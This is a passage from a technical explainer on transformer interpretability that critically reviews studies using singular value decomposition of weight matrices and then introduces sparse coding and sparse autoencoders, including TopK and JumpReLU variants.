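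Millidge and Black say a single edit rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, even when it affects the right word more than others. They think many layers do similar work, so the rest of the network makes up for what one matrix loses. Removing a concept would require editing many matrices together, and they had not yet worked out how to choose which ones.

### Depth and the distance to the output

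Readability rises with depth under both labelling methods. In GPT-2 medium, most singular vectors are unreadable at about layer 5 and earlier, and the clearest lists come from about layers 15 to 22. Millidge and Black explain this by saying that early layers piece together split words and handle punctuation and parts of speech, while later layers work with meanings a person would recognise.

It could also be an effect of token-space projection, which is least reliable in the network's early layers. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the projection's main limitation is that it assumes directions inside the network lie in the same space as the output vocabulary. If the network encodes the same concept differently in early and late layers, the output embedding will fit only the late version, and projecting an early direction will give a jumbled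 list of tokens even if the direction is meaningful.

Belrose and colleagues found that encodings do drift in this way. The covariance matrix of the activations changes gradually from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one. The projection also favours some vocabulary items over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the projection's average prediction differed from the model's real average prediction by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model. They also replaced the most influential part of an activation with the value from another text, and compared the change in the projected prediction with the change in the model's output. The two changes agreed better in later layers. The projection works reasonably well for GPT-2, but the same bias towards late layers probably affects that model to some degree.

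If drift were the whole explanation, correcting for it should make many more directions readable. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens makes this correction by training a linear map with an offset for each layer, which translates that layer's activations into the form the last layer uses. With the tuned lens, the readability score (the average similarity between the words in a list) for the directions that attention heads write to in Pythia 125M rose from 0.116 to 0.167. But the score for shuffled matrices also rose, from 0.070 to 0.116, so the margin over chance grew only from about 0.047 to 0.051. These are averages over all layers, so the gain could be larger in the early ones.

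There are two further reasons to doubt that closeness to the output fully explains readability. The first few layers did worst in the hand labels, which cover directions that MLP layers read from the residual stream. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so the stream starts out in the vocabulary's space, and these layers should have done well if directions only had to lie in that space to give themed lists. Also, the layers closest to the output are not always the most readable. In GPT-2 medium, the readability of the MLP output weights peaks in the middle of the network, and all three models show at least a mild decline at the end.

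The labelling rule probably contributes to the trend as well. Early layers contain directions for adverbs ending in "-ly", for numbers and for fragments of words that follow a space. A person can name these regularities, but a labeller looking for a shared meaning could easily reject them. The rise with depth is thus likely to be partly real and partly caused by the projection and the labelling rule. Molina saw a similar rise in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, from no readable heads in the first layer to most in the last, but used the same embedding to read them.

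### Word lists and what the network uses

A themed list depends on the embedding matrix as much as on the weight matrix under study. Related words have similar vectors, so any direction close to "fire" will also rank "flames" highly. The embedding matrix also has readable singular vectors. In a forum comment, Guevara reported that its top component tracks token frequency, and that others in the model GPT-J run from religion to technology and from positive to negative words. A coherent list is still some evidence about the weight matrix, because random directions do not usually lie so close to a cluster of words, but it doesn't show when the model activates that direction or whether the result matters.

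One reader compared the lists to latent semantic analysis, whose dimensions can also be interpretable after varimax rotation. That method uses no neural network, so themed dimensions can come from simple statistics about which words appear together. The reader was unsure whether this makes readable vectors poor evidence of "semantic processing" or means that much of what we call semantic processing is just statistics of this kind. The broad associations that Millidge and Black saw in earlier layers, such as words typical of news or sports articles, look most like the output of latent semantic analysis.

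A component can also matter for words that are not at the top of its list. A 2026 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research, splits a model's prediction into three parts: one directly from the current input, one through attention and one through the MLP layer. The model predicts "E", but the top tokens of the three parts are "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because it is the only continuation to which all three parts give a fairly high score.

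Several readers asked for tests of whether the model uses these directions. One suggested finding every output direction in the network related to fire, removing their direct contributions to the output, and checking whether the model still predicts "fire" where it should. Another asked what would happen if one removed all the unreadable singular vectors, or all the readable ones. Millidge and Black had tried neither. They planned work similar to the first suggestion, but suspected that the second would damage the network too much to be informative. It would still be useful to compare removing readable vectors with removing unreadable ones, matched for size. If both harmed the model's performance about equally, readability would be a poor guide to importance.

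Millidge and Black also concede that the network might use directions that combine several singular vectors, rather than the individual vectors. They could not rule this out with their method.

### Readers' objections to SVD itself

One objection in the discussion was that singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable. Millidge and Black replied that their original plot had been misleading, and that within the 64 meaningful ranks the singular values fall roughly exponentially, with none very close to its neighbours. But if 64 values are spread evenly over a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before, so the vectors may still be unstable.

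Another reader suspected that the opposition between the positive and negative ends of a vector was an artefact. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a matrix into parts without negative entries, would avoid it. A related comment distinguished directions from rays, which have only one end. If a network stores "fire" as a ray, a singular vector is the wrong kind of object to represent it, because it has two ends.

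The objection most relevant to the rest of the subject is that SVD returns too few directions for features in superposition. This limit applies to each matrix separately. Together, the 384 OV matrices of GPT-2 medium have up to 24,576 write directions, far more than the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream. But SVD doesn't show which vectors from different matrices represent the same feature.

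One reader used the same idea to explain why attention heads gave clearer lists than MLP layers. A head has a low rank, so it may handle only a few features, with little interference between them. This would make OV matrices the most readable, followed by MLP weights and then the embedding matrix, which has to represent every feature of every word. That fits the reader's observation that the first few principal components of token embeddings are interpretable and that later ones quickly become less so.

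The reader who pointed out the limit on the number of directions SVD can find suggested sparse coding, which has no such limit. Millidge and Black agreed that SVD would miss some directions but thought it might still find a reasonable fraction of the important ones. If the network stores similar features close together, a singular vector could also be a useful average of several features. They were already trying sparse coding in a parallel project.

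## What has later work found in the singular vectors of weights?

The GPT-2 study evaluated singular vectors mainly by their top tokens. Later studies have mostly used methods that don't rely on lists of tokens, such as comparing a matrix's singular values with those of a random matrix, or removing some of them and checking how the output changes.

### The singular values of an untrained matrix

Before training, a weight matrix normally holds independent random numbers. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how the singular values of such a matrix spread out. For a large matrix with m rows and n columns (m ≤ n), whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all singular values lie between

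s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

The singular values of an untrained square matrix range from 0 to 2s√n. If an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, m/n = 1/4 and the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n, so an untrained matrix of this shape has no singular values near zero. If a trained one does, training probably produced them, as it would any unusually large ones.

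Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this prediction with the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B, using each trained matrix's own variance as s². In all three models, the query matrices have singular values well above the predicted range, while those of the attention-output matrices W_O stay much closer to it. In Pythia, later layers have more large outliers than early ones. Pythia's MLP matrices and some of Llama's have outliers both above and below the predicted range.

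The result for W_O is a little surprising, because the GPT-2 study got many of its clearest word lists from the directions that attention heads write to. Both findings can be true, because the GPT-2 study decomposed each head's product W_O W_V, and the value matrices W_V do have outliers. Also, rotating a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so training could change the singular vectors a great deal without moving any value out of the predicted range. The lack of an outlier is therefore only weak evidence against learning, although the presence of one is evidence for it.

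To test whether the outliers are related to the data, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the covariance matrix of each layer's input activations. For every input singular vector of the weights, they took the largest dot product with any eigenvector of that covariance matrix. In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, this overlap exceeds 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and is considerably lower in between. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would have an overlap of only about 0.12. Pythia and Llama show broadly the same pattern, with exceptions in some layers.

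At the start of training, Pythia's singular vectors don't overlap with its activations. After 1,000 updates, those with large singular values do, but those with the smallest values in the MLP layers catch up only late in training.

### Removing singular values by group

Staats and colleagues also removed directions to test whether they matter to the output, since overlap with the activations doesn't show this. They sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well.

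Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did serious damage for every matrix type. In the MLP layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle of the ranking. Removing the smallest tenth changes the matrix least, by the Eckart–Young theorem, but it can still do more damage because a term's effect depends on the size of the activations' component along the right singular vector v_i as well as on the singular value.

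At least in Pythia, some of the lower-ranked singular vectors are not noise, which counts against reading only the top ones. The automatic labels in the GPT-2 study covered only about 3% of the singular vectors of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium. The Pythia experiment removed about 100 vectors at a time from each matrix, so it doesn't show which of the lower-ranked ones matter.

A second experiment used BERT and a data set of yes/no questions. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning the model (training it further on the questions) hardly reduced its accuracy, while removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning, and they warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment. However, the model that was fine-tuned after the removal could have learned to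 compensate for it. Removing the same values from the original and fine-tuned models, with no training afterwards, would have been a cleaner comparison. The warning is also speculative, because the experiment didn't involve any alignment training.

### Singular vectors that determine attention

The GPT-2 study got nowhere with query-key matrices, but SVD can still be useful there if we ask about attention scores rather than words. If r is the current token's stream vector and s is an earlier token's, the head's attention score (before scaling) is

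σ_1 (r · u_1)(v_1 · s) + σ_2 (r · u_2)(v_2 · s) + …

A term is large only if the current token has a large component along u_k and the earlier token has a large component along v_k. If the singular vectors are features, a head that attends to a token because of one or two features should get most of its score from one or two terms.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, began by testing this alignment in a network whose features they knew. They added an attention head to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. The network had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and they trained the head to attend whenever the current token had feature 0 and the earlier token had feature 1. After training, the head's query-key matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along those two features.

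Both features had also become orthogonal to all the others, as SVD requires. In the toy network, training moved only the features that the head had to recognise out of superposition. The same happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to recognise 20 pairs. That experiment avoided near-ties by giving each pair a different target strength, from 26 down to 7, but near-ties may occur in a real head. When a head has to recognise more features than it has dimensions, some of them share a singular vector.

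Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested only the prediction that few terms dominate. They used Pythia-160M and a standard task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". For the heads that earlier work had linked to this task, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the attended token's score and split the difference into its SVD terms. During training, these differences came to depend on fewer terms, and by the end one to four terms typically accounted for each difference.

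They also ran a control that the GPT-2 study lacked, randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which gives a matrix with the same rank and spectrum. The sparsity disappeared with the rotated vectors, so it can't be just a side effect of the matrix having a few large singular values. The biggest contributions often came from singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values, which agrees with what Staats and colleagues found in MLP layers.

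The count of one to four terms is probably too low. Franco and colleagues count the fewest terms that add up to at least the total, but terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 5, −4 and −4, the total is 2, so the count is one, although all four terms matter. Franco and colleagues also concede that a singular vector in a real model might follow a direction that many features share, rather than the direction of one feature.

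### Choosing the directions a task needs

Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a given task, usually treat an attention head or an MLP layer as a single unit. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split these units into singular directions and asked how few of them GPT-2 small needs for a task. Their method has four steps:

1. Fold the biases into the weight matrices, then compute the SVD of each head's query-key and OV matrices and of each MLP layer's input and output weights.
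2. Give every singular direction k a mask value m_k between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model on a prompt. Where m_k is below 1, replace part of the direction's input with its value from a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. (In query-key matrices, the mask only shrinks the term.)
4. Train the mask values, with all weights fixed, to keep the model's predictions close to the original while an L1 penalty pushes the values towards zero.

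Step 3 is a form of patching, so it avoids the problems of setting directions to zero. Ahmad and colleagues applied the method to indirect object identification and two other tasks. In the "greater than" task, the model must continue a sentence with a later year than the one already in the sentence. In the pronoun task, it must complete sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

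| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence from full model | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is strong. On the indirect object task, the masked model loses nine points of accuracy. Its exact-match score of 0.33 on "greater than" is low, although that task accepts many answers. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in these matrices, so if the 8.7% left for the indirect object task applies to all of them, about 3,200 remain, which is still a large number.

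The mask values were highest in heads that earlier work had already identified as important for the indirect object task, such as the "name movers", which copy a name from earlier in the sentence. This is a useful check because Ahmad and colleagues did not give the method this information. They then examined one name mover, head 6 of layer 9. On the 7th direction of its query-key matrix, names score +3.5 on average and action words like "went" and "gave" score −4.4. The 28th direction responds to names, and more strongly to the first mention of "Kevin" (5.2) than to the second (2.1). These interpretations are based on prompts that all follow a similar pattern, so the 7th direction might instead separate capitalised words from lower-case ones, or nouns from verbs.

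For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues found OV directions that raise the score of "he" or "she". They replaced each direction's component with its average from prompts of the opposite gender. They also multiplied the singular values, by 20 in one table, and the model switched pronouns almost every time only at the higher multipliers. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun when amplified, but it is weaker evidence that they determine it at their normal strength.

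Ahmad and colleagues report that the trained mask preserves the model's predictions much better than keeping the largest singular directions or a random selection, but the main text gives no figures for either alternative. It also doesn't include results from training the same mask on a different set of axes, which is a more serious gap. A trained mask might find a small sufficient subset among a head's neurons or even among randomly rotated directions, so this comparison is needed to show that the singular vectors are special. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the link between singular directions and meaningful subroutines lacks a formal justification.

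### The first singular vector

In parallel with the work on GPT-2, Brown and colleagues studied convolutional networks (which process images with small filters) trained on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet data sets. They projected each layer's activations onto the singular vectors of its weights, treated the results like neurons and looked at the images that activated them most. Some singular directions were easier to interpret than the network's own neurons, but the first singular vector was hard to interpret, as it was in GPT-2. These are qualitative impressions, without counts.

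Newer examples fit the pattern. In the name mover head that Ahmad and colleagues examined, the first query-key direction gives the first token of the text, whatever it is, scores 20 to 25 times larger than those of later tokens. The same happens in other heads and on other tasks. In the output embedding of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction corresponds to punctuation and words like "the" and "and".

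The directions with the largest singular values may be dull, but removing those values seriously damaged Pythia, so a direction's readability is not a reliable guide to its importance at either end of the singular value ranking.

### SVD instead of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders need a lot of activations and computing time to train, and they only approximate the activations they are trained on. Several papers from 2026 offer weight SVD as an alternative that needs less computation. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2's MLP layers into "detector-effector units". Each unit pairs a singular vector that detects an input pattern with one that the layer writes out in response. They then estimate how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They report that this method finds the main pathways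 orders of magnitude faster than methods that require training, while staying faithful to the weights.

SVD's speed is a real advantage, but an expected one, since SVD involves no training. Its faithfulness to the weights is no reason to prefer the singular vectors, because any complete set of orthogonal input directions reproduces the matrix exactly. A case for preferring them would require comparing them with rotated directions, and with sparse autoencoder features, on how well each unit's meaning predicts its effect.

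Manvi and Tajreen (2026) compared SVD with alternatives in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, a preprint from the company Aquin Labs. They cut each weight matrix of Google's Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns, typically 512 wide, and took the top two singular directions of each block. They then measured the average share of the layer output's squared length that lies along each direction. For the MLP output weights of layer 12, this share exceeded that of a random direction by 0.122 for the block directions and by 0.015 for the singular vectors of the whole matrix.

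That gap is less impressive than it looks. With the default settings, these weights give 18 blocks and 36 directions. The singular vectors of the whole matrix are orthogonal, so the shares of the output covered by 36 of them add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can nearly coincide, so the same part of the output can be counted more than once. Comparing how much of the output each set of directions covers jointly would settle the matter, but Manvi and Tajreen made that comparison only between the blocks and random directions. Their headline result, that all 182 matrices pass, means little because the procedure tries several settings for each matrix and keeps the best one that passes.

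In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applies SVD to the output embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and lists the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, some directions correspond to software terms or the vocabulary of formal specifications. In Gemma, the most coherent direction corresponds to English spellings with the long s, which printers used before the nineteenth century. Several of Qwen's directions correspond to Korean characters. Miyashita also reports that Qwen has directions with vocabulary unfit to print, before and after instruction training, and suggests using such lists to audit a model's training data before release.

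This study returns to reading top tokens, with fewer safeguards than the GPT-2 study. It reports no random baseline and no intervention, and it lists only the positive end of each direction, although the sign is arbitrary. Its coherence score is the average cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of the top tokens, but some similarity is guaranteed because these tokens were chosen for having a large component along the same direction. The study also does not centre the embeddings, and in Gemma the first singular value is 3.8 times the second, which is what a large mean vector would produce.

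Directions are also weak evidence about training data. Miyashita takes the long-s direction as a sign that Gemma's training data contained many old books. But the paper also notes that tokens that hardly occur in training can end up with nearly identical embedding vectors. A tight cluster of odd spellings could therefore mean that they were either common or very rare in the training data.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) addresses another weakness of word lists, which is that they are incomplete. It applies SVD to the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. It then rebuilds each singular vector as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive coefficients, rather than listing the nearest words. This is a form of sparse coding that describes directions SVD has already chosen.

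### Testing a word list by steering

Manvi and Tajreen's steering test is their most useful experiment for anyone reading word lists. They added a small multiple of a direction to Gemma's residual stream and recorded how every vocabulary item's score changed. If token-space projection works, the items whose scores rise most should be those at the top of the direction's word list. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

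For directions from MLP layers, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.15 and 0.54 in layers 9 to 12, and 0.91 in the last layer. Attention directions had higher correlations in the early layers, up to 0.53, and reached 0.75 in the last layer. The high values in the last layer are expected, because almost no computation happens between it and the output. The early MLP values are more informative, because they show that in those layers even a word list with a clear theme is almost useless for predicting how its direction affects the output.

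A themed list can be checked by intervening on the direction, as Ahmad and colleagues did, or by repeating the measurement with rotated vectors that keep the same singular values, as Franco and colleagues did. None of these studies reports both checks for the same individual direction.

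## How can sparse coding find more directions than dimensions?

SVD runs out of directions because it requires them to be orthogonal. Sparse coding drops this requirement and instead requires each activation vector to be a combination of only a few directions. Given many activation vectors x, the task is to find one matrix D, the dictionary, and a vector of coefficients c for each x, such that

x ≈ Dc, with most entries of c equal to zero

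The atoms are the columns of D, and they can far outnumber the dimensions of x. Neither D nor the coefficients are known beforehand.

The method comes from research on vision. Simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex area V1, respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field had shown that such responses can arise from a code for natural images that keeps most units inactive at any time. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap, and a sparse code uses only the ones needed for a given image. The coefficients are therefore not a linear function of the input, unlike in SVD, where each coefficient is a dot product with x. This nonlinearity allows sparse coding to separate more features than there are dimensions, but it makes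 the coefficients harder to compute.

Writing x as Dc assumes that features combine by addition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this in an image model. They added the activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave a significant result compared with a baseline, while the raw pixels did not. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and doesn't show that every feature behaves this way.

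### The sparse code for the triangle

The most natural measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, but minimising it directly means searching through combinations of atoms. A dictionary of 512 atoms has about 290 billion different sets of five. The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, which is much easier to minimise. The full objective is the sum over all activation vectors of

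‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where ‖c‖₁ is the L1 cost and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

Suppose the three features from before, g1 = (1, 0), g2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and g3 = (−1/2, −√3/2), are active one at a time. If the dictionary contains all three, the code for g2 is (0, 1, 0), which has an L1 norm of 1. In the SVD axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same vector has coefficients −1/2 and √3/2, with an L1 norm of 1/2 + √3/2 ≈ 1.37. The average L1 norm over the three features is 1.24 in the SVD axes, and no other pair of orthogonal axes gives a lower average.

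With three atoms in two dimensions, every vector has infinitely many exact codes. Since g1 + g2 + g3 = 0, we can add the same number t to all three coefficients without changing the vector they produce. So every exact code for g2 has the form (t, 1 + t, t). If coefficients cannot be negative, t is at least 0, and the sum of the coefficients, which sparse coding penalizes, is 1 + 3t. This sum is smallest only when t = 0, so (0, 1, 0) is the unique exact code with the smallest penalty.

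The activations also determine the dictionary. If all atoms have length 1, the absolute values of the coefficients in an exact code for x add up to at least the length of x, because the scaled atoms form a path from the origin to x, which can't be shorter than a straight line. The sum equals the length of x only if every step of the path points along x. Each activation vector in the example has length 1, so three atoms can give a sum of 1 for all of them only if the atoms are g1, g2 and g3. This holds however often each feature occurs, whereas the SVD directions changed with the frequencies. Unlike SVD, which ranks its directions by singular value, sparse coding returns the atoms in no particular order.

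The L1 penalty also distinguishes the triangle from points spread evenly around a circle, which SVD failed to do. With g1, g2 and g3 as atoms, the penalty averages 1.65 for points on the circle, compared with 1 for the triangle. But a sparse coding algorithm set to find three atoms will still return three for the circle, so the dictionary it returns is not evidence that the data contain separate features.

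### Alternating between coefficients and atoms

The classical algorithm starts from a random dictionary and repeats two steps:

1. Keep D fixed and find the coefficients for each x that minimise the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and adjust D to reduce the reconstruction error, with every atom held at length 1.

Suppose the atoms start at angles of 20, 110 and 250 degrees, while the true features lie at 0, 120 and 240. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the L1 penalty with a rule that each code uses one atom with a positive coefficient. Step 1 then matches each feature with the nearest atom, so g1 gets the atom at 20 degrees with a coefficient of cos 20° ≈ 0.94. Step 2 turns each atom towards the activations that use it, which recovers all three features in one round.

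A bad starting point can prevent this. If the atoms begin at 115, 140 and 300 degrees, g2 uses the first one, and g1 and g3 both have to use the third. The best single direction for g1 and g3 is halfway between them, at 300 degrees, so the third atom stays where it is. The atom at 140 degrees is unused, so it doesn't move either. Neither step makes the objective worse, but the algorithm can get stuck with one unused atom and another that matches no feature.

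### When a known dictionary gives the right code

The first of the two steps is easier to analyse on its own. Suppose we know the true dictionary and want to recover which atoms produced x. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a sufficient condition for two standard methods to succeed. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that overlaps most with x, subtracts from x its best fit using the atoms chosen so far, and repeats with the remainder. Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces x exactly.

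The simplest version of the condition uses μ, the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two atoms. Both methods recover every code that has fewer than

(1 + 1/μ)/2

active atoms. If the atoms are orthogonal, μ is 0 and there is no limit. In the triangle, μ is 1/2 and the bound is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature. With two, it can fail. The vector g1 + g2 equals −g3, so a method that allows negative coefficients will choose the single atom g3 with a coefficient of −1. Forbidding negative coefficients solves the problem in this case, because every remaining exact code has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the cheapest is the correct one, (1, 1, 0).

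The guarantee looks weak for larger dictionaries. For example, 512 random directions in 256 dimensions form about 131,000 pairs, whose dot products are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√256 ≈ 0.06. The largest is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so μ is a little under 0.3. The bound is then about 2.3, which guarantees recovery only when at most two atoms are active. This is an estimate for random directions, not a measurement on a network.

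In practice, sparse coding can do much better than this bound, and the first experiments recovered random directions of this kind with about five active at once. The bound depends on the pair of atoms that overlaps most, while a typical pair overlaps by only about 0.05. It must also cover the worst combination of atoms and signs, in which all the interference adds up. With five active atoms of strength 1, the interference on an absent atom could then reach about 1.4. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical interference is about √5 × 0.06 ≈ 0.14. The compressed sensing results mentioned earlier allow more active atoms because they rely on properties of the whole dictionary, which random directions satisfy with high probability.

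Real features may overlap more than random directions, especially if the network stores related features close together. All these results also assume a known dictionary, so they don't guarantee that an algorithm will find the right atoms.

### The sparse autoencoder

The classical method has to solve an optimisation problem for every activation vector. This becomes expensive with hundreds of millions of vectors and thousands of atoms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with one learned linear map followed by a ReLU:

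c = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d c + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which computes the coefficients. The second is the decoder, which reconstructs the activation as x̂, and the columns of W_d are the atoms. The training loss has the same form as before:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

with α in the role of λ. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the atoms together. After training, computing a code takes two cheap operations instead of an iterative search.

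Both methods need the atoms to have a fixed length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could make every atom ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, which would cut the L1 penalty by 90% without changing the reconstruction or making the code any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by holding the atoms at unit length.

The offsets vary between designs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a standard version that subtracts a learned vector before encoding and adds it back after decoding. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, start the decoder's offset at the mean or geometric median of the activations, much like centring in PCA. Without an offset, some atoms would have to represent the activations' average.

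Cunningham and colleagues also use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, so W_e is the transpose of W_d. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the direction that represents it. Using one set of weights also halves the memory needed and avoids having to choose which of the two directions to interpret. Sharing weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but they saw some loss on MLP activations.

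This simple encoder can be exactly right for the triangle. Suppose the rows of W_e are g1, g2 and g3, and the offsets are zero. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference, as before, and the decoder returns that feature.

### What the cheaper encoder gives up

A solver chooses all the coefficients together, so once one atom accounts for part of x, the others no longer need to. The encoder computes each coefficient from a separate dot product, so it can't adjust one coefficient based on the others.

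This matters when two features are active together. For g1 + g2, the encoder above gives the code (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the reconstruction has half the right length. No other weights fix this. Suppose the first unit, with weights w, had to output 1 whenever g1 is active, alone or with one other feature. Then adding g2 or g3 to g1 must leave the unit's output unchanged, so w must be orthogonal to both g2 and g3. In two dimensions, only w = 0 is orthogonal to both, and a unit with zero weights gives the same output for every input. A solver that forbids negative coefficients does find the right code, (1, 1, 0), as above.

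O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. If two or more features can be active at once and the features outnumber the dimensions, an encoder of this kind cannot recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing shows that recovery is possible. Statisticians call it amortised inference when a learned function replaces a separate optimisation for each input, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also describes SAEs this way, and adds that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code, so an SAE may still do well on the combinations of features that are common in real data.

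O'Neill and colleagues compared classical sparse coding with an SAE on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, sparse coding's coefficients had a correlation with the true ones over 10% higher than the SAE's. Its dictionary atoms were also about 10% better, which suggests that a poor encoder harms the dictionary it is trained with.

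They then trained three kinds of encoder on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 9, each with 16,896 atoms for 768 dimensions. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o write an explanation of each atom from the text that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of these predictions, where 1 is perfect.

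| Encoder | Normalised reconstruction error | Active atoms per token | Atoms never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map and ReLU | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | about 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did better than the standard SAE on every measure except unused atoms. The iterative solver's atoms were not more interpretable than the SAE's, but O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned the solver for a problem of this size. Its count of active atoms also depends on treating very small coefficients as zero.

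There is still a reason to prefer a weak encoder: a stronger one might extract features that are present in the activations but that the transformer doesn't use. A neuron in the next MLP layer also reads the residual stream with a dot product and a nonlinear function, so it may be unable to detect a feature that takes a hundred steps of optimisation to recover. O'Neill and colleagues consider it too strict to limit the encoder in this way, because the activations are themselves the product of many layers of computation. That explains how the network could write complex features, but not how later layers could read them. Several later layers together could decode more than a single neuron can, though, so the concern isn't decisive. The F1 scores don't settle whether the transformer uses the features, since they only measure how well an explanation predicts when an atom is active.

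### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

The L1 penalty has a side effect that is easy to see with a single atom. Suppose the correct coefficient is 2 and the penalty has weight 1. The autoencoder then chooses the x that minimises

(2 − x)² + x

The derivative is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. At this value, the reduction in the penalty more than offsets the added reconstruction error. In general, a lone atom whose correct coefficient is a gets a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. This reduction, called shrinkage, is the same for every active coefficient, so weak features lose proportionally more. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 2 loses a quarter of its size and one of 0.6 loses five sixths.

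Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the atoms and the choice of active atoms fixed, and adjusted only the active coefficients to minimise reconstruction error. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the coefficients tended to increase, as expected if the penalty had made them too small.

Their own remedy is TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero:

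c = TopK(W_e(x − b))

The vector b is the learned offset. Since k now sets the number of active atoms, the loss needs only the reconstruction error, and no penalty shrinks the coefficients. In the triangle with one active feature, k = 1 gives exactly (0, 1, 0). When Gao and colleagues repeated their test on TopK autoencoders, the coefficients changed less and did not tend to increase. But correcting the coefficients of the L1 autoencoders removed only part of the difference in reconstruction error between the two kinds, so the L1 penalty has other disadvantages besides shrinkage.

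A drawback of TopK is that every token must use the same number of atoms, however simple or complicated its context. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to fix the average number. BatchTopK, a variant listed in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), does this by keeping the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more atoms than others.

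Other variants separate the decision about whether an atom is active from the size of its coefficient. A gated SAE uses a separate computation for each. JumpReLU, also known as ProLU, sets everything at or below a positive threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Suppose a feature that is present gives a reading of 1, and interference gives one that is absent a reading of 0.3. A ReLU with an offset of −0.3 removes the interference but also reduces the real reading to 0.7, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and keeps the real reading at 1. However, JumpReLU's output jumps at the threshold, so gradient descent gets no useful signal about where to put the threshold, and training has to use an approximate gradient.

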